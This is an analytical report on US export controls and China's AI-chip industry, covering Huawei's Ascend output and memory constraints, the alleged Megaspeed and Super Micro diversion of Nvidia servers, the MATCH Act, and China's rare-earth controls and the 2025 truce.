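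China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to make HBM by the start of 2026. Huawei responded by designing two versions of its new chip. The 950PR uses slower memory, probably an ordinary Chinese type, and is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less data movement. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and is better suited to generating the answer.

The shortage hadn't eased by the end of the year. In late November, Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own memory without naming the manufacturer (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). In December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM (Peddie, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, 2026). Its researchers are due to present a custom memory design at a conference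 in February 2027, with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard, but the design may be years away from mass production.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Many of the Ascend chips sold so far contain logic dies from Taiwan. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei got the dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, which ordered them as if for itself. Epoch AI values the wafers at about $500 million. McGuire estimates that Huawei got nearly three million dies over 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two, so that would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips, again before losses.

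TSMC's factory was subject to US rules throughout, but the check on the customer failed. BIS therefore issued a foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025, covering packaging companies as well as factories, which introduced the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer with temporary authorisation that meets set criteria. A firm like Sophgo could no longer get its order through simply by giving a plausible account of what the chip was for.

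Approvals have been slow. In April 2026 BIS gave designers about eight more months to apply, until 31 December 2026, and said it also needed the time to process applications. It expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. The rule makes it harder for another company to do what Sophgo did, but it came after the dies had reached Huawei. SemiAnalysis thinks this stock of dies is running out too.

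### How many chips, and how good

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as the central case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. In 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 800,000. The aggressive case may therefore have been accurate, which is a reason for caution about low forecasts for later years. But foreign parts account for much of the difference between what China could make and what Huawei sold. Engineers who took a 910C apart found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

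For 2026, Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips it could make with that memory. The total is 1.5 million chips, which is also what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. McGuire's scenarios for the year were one million and two million. Epoch AI converts its total to 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its processing power relative to an Nvidia H100. The last column below divides that total among the chips, using the Ascend 950's rate of about half an H100.

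| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is just under 4% of that, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. Chips with Chinese HBM amount to only half a percent of Nvidia's output, and even that may be too high if Downing is right that nobody in China makes HBM in volume. With the 950PR included, the output that China could probably sustain without foreign memory is about 2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure for smuggled memory is speculative,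 since it is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 8,000 on total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. That is half the TPP of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, and less than that of Huawei's own 910C. Tom's Hardware nevertheless places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, probably because the 950PR performs 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Its 4-bit speed roughly matches the H100's 8-bit speed, and the H100 is no faster with 4-bit numbers. The 950PR is therefore more useful than its TPP suggests to buyers whose models work well with 4-bit arithmetic.

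How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's in practice depends on the task. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, according to McGuire. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, more recently said that it takes about four Ascends to match one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* finds that ratio broadly plausible for the 950 series. The same article notes that Huawei is more competitive at running models than at training them, because running them depends more on memory speed. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. One such system, with 384 chips, draws nearly four times the power of comparable Nvidia equipment.

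In September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by nine months, while admitting that it couldn't meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. By 2028, memory should be less of a problem because CXMT is expanding quickly, and the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more.

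Huawei's output might grow a great deal and still remain far below Nvidia's. In a scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times as much as in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2028. The gap is reassuring if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but not if the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese army, which needs far fewer.

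### Did the controls speed this up?

Huawei's output grew under the controls, but critics of the controls need to show that the controls caused the growth. In September 2026 several news sites reported a finding that seemed to show this. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, relayed Morgan Stanley data on 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five works on a technology for which China depends on other countries. That share is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the share before October 2022 or the trend in industries not subject to controls. The exchange opened in 2019 to raise money for technology companies, so some of these firms would surely have listed without the controls.

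Market share is no better as evidence. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But keeping imports out raises the domestic share even if domestic factories make no more than before, and Beijing has also been discouraging Nvidia purchases. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, concludes that the bans failed, citing a European Commission study by Bonnet and colleagues in which China's share of the world market for all semiconductors rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. But most of China's growth has been in older kinds of chip, where its capacity grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025, according to CSIS. That growth began years before the controls and is mostly in products they don't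 cover.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to develop its own chip industry regardless. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 that aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025. The first big US chip restriction of the recent era, against the telecoms company ZTE, came more than two years later, in April 2018. BIS says Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades".

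This answers only part of the objection. Beijing may have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies preferred Nvidia's, and according to Epoch AI they still do when they can get them. The ban gave Huawei demanding customers with no alternative, which industrial policy had struggled to provide. Such customers find faults that Huawei can then fix. Nvidia improved its software in much this way, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei could do the same, though it sees only the beginnings of this so far.

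The ban on chips raises demand for Huawei's Ascends, while the controls on equipment and memory limit how many Huawei can supply. If Washington had banned only the chips, the critics would probably be right by now. With both in place, Huawei has more orders than it can fill. McGuire reads this as evidence that the controls are working, and the case is strong on the number of chips Huawei can supply. But the equipment controls also create captive customers for Chinese toolmakers, as the chip ban does for Huawei. One of these toolmakers, Naura, introduced a machine for bonding stacked dies in March 2026.

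A good test of whether a given rule made Chinese companies innovate more would compare the companies it affected with similar ones it didn't, looking at research spending and patents before and after. The better-known studies measure effects on American companies instead. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies in a leading American index of chip shares and found no effect on their innovation. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, the New York Fed concluded in April 2024 that the controls impose significant costs on American producers.

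Even a well-designed study of Chinese firms would have trouble separating the effects of export controls from those of subsidies. The Chinese government subsidizes the same technologies that the United States restricts, so a jump in research spending after 2022 could come from the subsidies, which could themselves be a response to the controls. Firms can also easily file patents without having a working product. The number of usable memory stacks that CXMT ships each year would be a more informative measure.

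Wessner takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), also for CSIS, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Wessner recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. The evidence on Huawei fits this view fairly well. Whether a delay justifies the controls depends on what the United States does with the time and whether its allies keep cooperating.

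### What the MATCH Act would ask of allies

Congress may soon strain that cooperation. The MATCH Act would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to American ones. On 8 December 2026 the House and the Senate each released a draft of the annual defence bill containing the same version of the act, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Neither chamber had voted by the next day.

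The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give US agencies 60 days to list the machines that China can't make in volume at a comparable standard, and the factories to cut off. By day 150, the agencies would have to either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name the countries that don't. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps. The United States would then apply its own rules to companies from the named countries. Any American content would bring a machine under US jurisdiction, as would a chip presumably made with American technology, so the rules would cover nearly all modern machines.

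The bill would extend the existing controls to every deep ultraviolet immersion machine, including the older models that ASML can still sell to many Chinese customers. It would also extend them to servicing, which it defines to include repairs, software updates, remote diagnosis and training. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing would affect the machines that Chinese factories already have. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's sponsor in the Senate, says it would cut off all facilities of five companies, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. Congress has already softened the bill with an amendment that removed a blanket ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

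The Dutch government objects mainly to the reach of American law. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far", and flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The company has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real, because the restrictions would give allied toolmakers a reason to design American parts out of their machines and Chinese factories another reason to buy Chinese equipment.

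Supporters of the bill can answer that its core list covers machines for which China has no good substitute, so Chinese factories couldn't simply switch. How long that stays true is uncertain. The act would expire after five years, at the end of 2031 if it became law this winter, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

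## Megaspeed and the smuggling of restricted chips

Huawei can't fill its orders, and many Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips anyway. Some get restricted chips through diversion. The most closely studied suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Its internal records list billions of dollars in deals for Nvidia hardware, and on 8 December 2026 US prosecutors alleged that it had helped divert such hardware to China. They haven't charged Megaspeed itself, and the company denies wrongdoing.

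### What Megaspeed ordered

Until BIS extended its licence requirements in November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips freely and build a large, lawful business renting them to customers in China. An export official looking at the paperwork could not tell that business from a smuggling operation until the chips moved again.

Reuters reviewed 110 entries from Megaspeed's records for 2024 and 2025, which add up to about $13.3 billion. That isn't what Megaspeed spent on chips. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The hardware orders are more informative. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded these with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server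 maker Inspur:

| Hardware | Units | Recorded price | Price per unit | Chips (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,900 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,700 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 | 18,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | $199 million | $243,000 | 6,500 |
| GB300 modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |

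The last column assumes eight chips in each server and 72 in each GB300 module, since $3.2 million is about the price of a full rack. On those assumptions, the orders come to roughly 70,000 chips.

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, appears repeatedly in the records as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both equal about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than Speedmatrix recorded paying for each GB300 module. A customer that deposits the full price of a machine is financing its purchase, even if the contract is labelled a rental. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of the orders above, so Megaspeed may well have bought those servers for Apex.

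None of this proves smuggling. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the licences that some of the deals may have needed. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) points out that the records also don't prove that any hardware physically entered China. The records fit a rental business in Southeast Asia at least as well as they fit smuggling.

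### From the first inquiry to the indictment

*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (US Department of Justice, 2026) gives the US government's account of the investigation. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

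According to Megaspeed's records, the $804 million GB300 order dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. A "no sell" list applies to Nvidia's own sales, but much of Nvidia's hardware reaches customers through server makers such as Aivres. It is unknown whether Aivres delivered the order.

Prosecutors in New York brought the first charges in a related case in March 2026. They accused three people of conspiring to send servers made by the American company Super Micro to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager there; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, prosecutors said an unnamed Southeast Asian company placed the orders as a front. The export control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun pleaded guilty in October.

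On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to buy advanced American technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can therefore list a company for what it might do, on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction would require. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

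The December indictment replaced the one from March and added a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, who owns and runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors say the company has ties to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), they allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The alleged scheme involved more than $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in total, and it isn't clear how much of that was for Megaspeed. The servers in the table above are different ones, which Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres. The charges and the leaked records therefore cover largely separate transactions, and neither set of figures confirms the other.

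Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Shao and Chang are fugitives, so they may never stand trial. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro either, and the company blames "three rogue individuals" and says it has blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business". Police in Singapore found no offence, though investigations there continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Breaking a US export rule isn't automatically a crime under another country's law, so the Singapore finding doesn't settle the American case.

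### Where the checks failed

An export control of this kind relies on what the seller learns about the buyer before the sale and what inspectors find afterwards. If the allegations are true, the defendants got around both checks. Prosecutors say the defendants used a pass-through company to hide the real customers and, after the working servers had left for China, set up dummy ones for inspectors to count. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* reports that prosecutors also accuse Liaw of pressing Super Micro's compliance staff, who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases, to "speed up their compliance review".

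Blocking a customer by name is a weak defence if someone else can place the order. In July 2025, five months after Super Micro says it cut off Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that the company was taking orders for Nvidia servers and urged Shao to order 256 quickly. US Attorney General Todd Blanche says Shao used front companies to hide that such orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026).

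Under US law, an exporter breaks the rules if it goes ahead with a sale knowing that a violation will follow, and the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of one. A company can't protect itself by avoiding the facts, and before it ships it has to resolve warning signs, such as a buyer that won't say who will use the goods. But in an ordinary sale with no such signs, an exporter had no general duty to find out where a server was a year after delivery.

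A buyer's billing address reveals little about where its chips are. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing. This is common and legal, so treating the difference as a measure of smuggling would give far too high a figure.

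### Huang's two statements

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of smuggling, saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. Servers are shipped as freight, so their weight would not prevent smuggling. The same month, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed.

Huang gave a different answer at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. This was a general admission, and he also told lawmakers that week that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed in particular. Prosecutors unsealed the new indictment a few days later. Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

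In a written statement to the committee, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This is a weaker standard than the one in the regulations, since a seller can be aware of a high probability of diversion without believing that it is happening. Huang also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and described new compliance posts and Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia built to help detect smuggling.

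The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by grouping smuggling with the use of third-country intermediaries and remote access, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Smuggling and remote access can both give Chinese developers the use of American chips, but renting chips remotely was legal for the whole period covered by Megaspeed's records, so estimates of diversion need to exclude it.

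### How many chips reach China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the most cited estimates of chip smuggling in June 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Grunewald and Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, so the median is best treated as a rough guess.

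SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would power 1.2 million H100s at about 1.25 kilowatts each, before cooling. The actual number of chips is probably lower, because newer chips draw more power. This figure is a running total, while the CNAS estimate covers only one year, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But the total relies partly on private data that outsiders can't check.

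SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, but most of this gap could come from a difference in accounting. Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, while China records imports by where they were made. If a factory in Taiwan makes a $400,000 server and ships it to a dealer in Malaysia, who sells it on to China, Taiwan counts the $400,000 as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The same gap would appear if the server were one that anybody may sell to China.

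The 75-fold gap therefore shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that the trade is illegal. To argue that it is, Nanos and colleagues rely on prices. Dividing value by quantity for the Indonesian and Malaysian trade gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must contain AI chips. Prices are much better evidence than the gap, but they still can't separate restricted chips from permitted ones. Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China, but the H200s are supposed to travel through the United States, so permitted H200 sales wouldn't explain expensive servers arriving from Malaysia.

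SemiAnalysis estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The table converts the main figures into numbers of chips. Dollar amounts are converted on the assumption that each server holds eight chips. The assumed server price is $350,000 to $450,000 for the trade statistics and the price of Megaspeed's H100 servers for the indictment.

| Source | What it covers | Reported amount | Chips (approx.) |
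|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips (median) | 140,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade statistics | Servers shipped in 2026 | $11 billion | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Restricted chips in China | 1.5 gigawatts | Up to 1.2 million |
| December 2026 indictment | One alleged scheme | $2.5 billion | 80,000 |

The indictment makes the lowest CNAS figures hard to believe as a guide to later years. If prosecutors are right, a single group moved, or tried to move, eight times as many chips as CNAS's lowest estimate for all of 2024. The SemiAnalysis total is plausible but unproven. SemiAnalysis also believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of these chips, and trade figures for Southeast Asia wouldn't include those.

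### Who enforces the rules

BIS is a small agency for this job. While Megaspeed was placing its orders, Congress gave BIS about $191 million a year for all its work, including chip enforcement. The GB300 order alone was worth four times as much. One export control officer, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. Such an officer can visit a handful of data centres a year and count the machines, but counting would not reveal whether some were dummy servers.

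Prosecutors have become more active. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. In one of the larger earlier cases, announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to their part in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The alleged Super Micro scheme is more than 15 times that size. The Justice Department also reports an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases.

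These cases are slow. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and didn't blacklist it until November 2026, at least 22 months later. Some of the delay may have been justified, since a public listing can warn suspects and lead them to destroy evidence. But until then, Megaspeed could keep ordering from any supplier willing to sell to it.

Congress has reacted to the affair by adding three export control bills to the House's final version of the annual defence bill, as The Business Times reports in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where chips are.

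### Does leakage defeat the control?

The answer depends on which of the four aims the control is meant to serve. If the aim is to keep AI chips away from the Chinese army, smuggling on this scale probably defeats it, since every estimate above far exceeds the few thousand chips the army might need.

The leak matters much less for the overall balance of computing power. Suppose 220,000 Nvidia B200s, a figure in the middle of the range from the trade statistics, reached China in 2026. Each is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, so they would add about 500,000 H100-equivalents to the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei. The total would equal 6% of Nvidia's output, compared with just under 4% for Huawei alone. This would increase the supply to Chinese developers by more than half but only modestly reduce the American lead in total compute.

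The effect on a particular laboratory could be larger than these averages suggest. Megaspeed's records show that its largest H100 order was for about 18,900 chips, nine times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. There is no proof that those chips went to China, but the order shows that an intermediary can at least try to buy a whole training cluster at once. That makes it harder to assume, as supporters of the controls sometimes argue, that smuggled chips arrive in small, scattered lots that are of little use for training a frontier model.

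Smuggling still puts buyers in China at a disadvantage. They have to pay intermediaries, wait longer and manage without normal support from the manufacturer, and they can't plan next year's data centre around a supply that prosecutors might shut down. A GB300 rack also needs liquid cooling and specialist installation. It is uncertain how much all this adds to the price. Megaspeed recorded fairly ordinary prices for its servers, so any large premium would have to be added when the chips are resold.

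Chinese companies could legally rent the best chips in Malaysia, so many had no need to smuggle them, which may also partly explain the low estimates of smuggling. BIS closed much of that route in November 2026, and the incentive to smuggle chips into China has probably grown as a result. If enforcement doesn't improve too, smuggled chips in China will replace some of the computing power that Chinese companies used to rent, and no American company will be able to switch those chips off.

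## China's rare-earth controls and the 2025 truce

China, like the United States, controls something its rival can't easily buy elsewhere. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, especially in strong magnets. In October 2025, ten days after a new American export rule, the Chinese government announced export controls on rare earths that applied far beyond its borders. A month later, both governments suspended their new measures. The truce now expires on 10 January 2027.

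### Six weeks in autumn 2025

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS extends its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones |
| 30 September | The Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner |
| 4 October | China bars Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting |
| 9 October | China announces its widest rare-earth controls so far |
| 10 October | President Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods |
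| 30 October | Trump and President Xi agree a truce in Busan, South Korea |
| 7 to 10 November | Both governments suspend their new rules for about a year |

The American affiliates rule was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from avoiding restrictions by buying through subsidiaries with other names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) called this workaround a "significant loophole". The rule automatically extends the restrictions on a listed company to any company it owns at least half of. BIS explained in the Federal Register that listed companies' stakes are added together, so a firm in which two of them each hold 30% is also restricted.

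WireScreen, which sells data on company ownership and so stood to gain from the rule, calculated that the rule extended restrictions from about 1,300 listed parties with links to China to more than 20,000 companies. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce the licence applications it received by only 245. Both figures could be right, because many of the affiliates probably buy nothing that needs an American licence, and an exporter may drop a customer rather than apply for one.

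The rule changed little for AI chips, because the 2023 ownership test already covered buyers with a Chinese parent company and stayed in force throughout the truce.

### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule applied to Nexperia as soon as it took effect. In June 2025, US officials had told the Dutch government that the company would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption, according to documents released by an Amsterdam court. The day after the American rule came out, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, and the court then suspended the chief executive. The Dutch economy minister said the reason was bad management, not American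 pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show whether that is true.

China replied by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70% of the chips from the company's European factories. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda, which had no part in the dispute, halted production at a plant in Mexico and told investors that the shortage would cost it about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit.

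China began exempting civilian orders in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order concerning Nexperia on 19 November. But Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, and its dispute with the company's Chinese unit continued after both governments eased their measures.

### How China copied the reach of American rules

The most far-reaching of the October measures is MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). MOFCOM is China's commerce ministry. The notice covers certain rare-earth metals and alloys, magnets that contain them, parts built with those magnets, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chip factories deposit thin films. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), a law firm's summary, matches its provisions to American ones:

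| Reason a foreign-made good needs a licence | US rules | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Usually 25% American content by value, 10% for a few destinations | 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value |
| Technology | Specified US technology or software helped make it | Chinese rare-earth technology helped make it |
| Buyer's owner | Listed companies own at least 50% | A listed company owns at least 50% |

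The technology row corresponds to the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS control an H200 made in Taiwan. China applied the same idea to magnets made with Chinese technology in other countries, such as Estonia.

The content threshold was much stricter than the American one. A German company selling a $200 electric motor to Mexico would need MOFCOM's permission if the motor's magnet contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the ordinary American threshold, US controls would apply only if the motor contained $50 of controlled American content. The Chinese rules would also require each seller in the supply chain to declare the share of Chinese rare earths to the next buyer.

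MOFCOM would, in principle, refuse export licences to military users. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses. These rules were milder than BIS's usual presumption of denial for China, but they would have given Beijing a say over supplies to every leading chip factory.

It is unclear how far these controls were a reply to the affiliates rule, although they came only ten days after it. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that the legal basis for Notice 61 dates from October 2024 and already drew on the foreign direct product rule, so MOFCOM had the tool ready almost a year before using it. The 50% clause, however, had no precedent in Chinese export law, and Jones Day thinks it was a direct response to the affiliates rule. MOFCOM defended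 the controls as "an internationally common practice", according to SMM, a metals information service.

The provisions on foreign-made goods never took effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended the notice on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). It is therefore unknown whether Chinese officials could have enforced them on a shipment from Germany to Mexico containing 20 cents' worth of dysprosium. BIS has had difficulty tracking even servers that cost $245,000 each.

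### What the shortages cost

The best figures on damage come from an earlier and narrower set of controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that magnets need to work at high temperatures. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, 74% less than a year before, according to Chinese customs data. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped building its Swift in Japan.

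Exports recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August, five times the May figure. By then the two governments had made a first deal, in which China approved more licences and the United States lifted restrictions it had imposed on chip-design software only weeks earlier. The deal made it hard for Chinese officials to believe the usual American statement that export controls were not up for negotiation.

Chip controls had also drawn retaliation before. In December 2024, the same week that BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Most observers saw the ban as retaliation, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America report carried by Alaska Native News.

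The costs of a cut-off therefore include losses in industries unrelated to AI, but these losses are hard to attribute to any one rule. China imposed the April controls in response to tariffs, so the carmakers' losses that spring would have happened even if the United States had never restricted chip exports.

### What the truce suspended and what it left

The Busan deal covered much more than technology. The United States capped the tariffs of Trump's second term at about 20% and China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). On export controls, the position in early December 2026 is as follows:

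| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls, including Notice 61 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on exports to US military users | In force |
| US controls on AI chips | In force, and stricter since November 2026 |

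Both governments suspended their rules without repealing them. BIS suspended the affiliates rule in a document that also schedules its return, so the rule will take effect again unless officials act. China's suspensions also expire on fixed dates.

The original suspensions were to end in November 2026. In September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue for two more months (ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). Both governments extended their suspensions on 9 November. The United States continued to suspend its expanded end-user controls for affiliates (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth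 controls until January* (2026)) and on restrictions against 16 American companies and organisations (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

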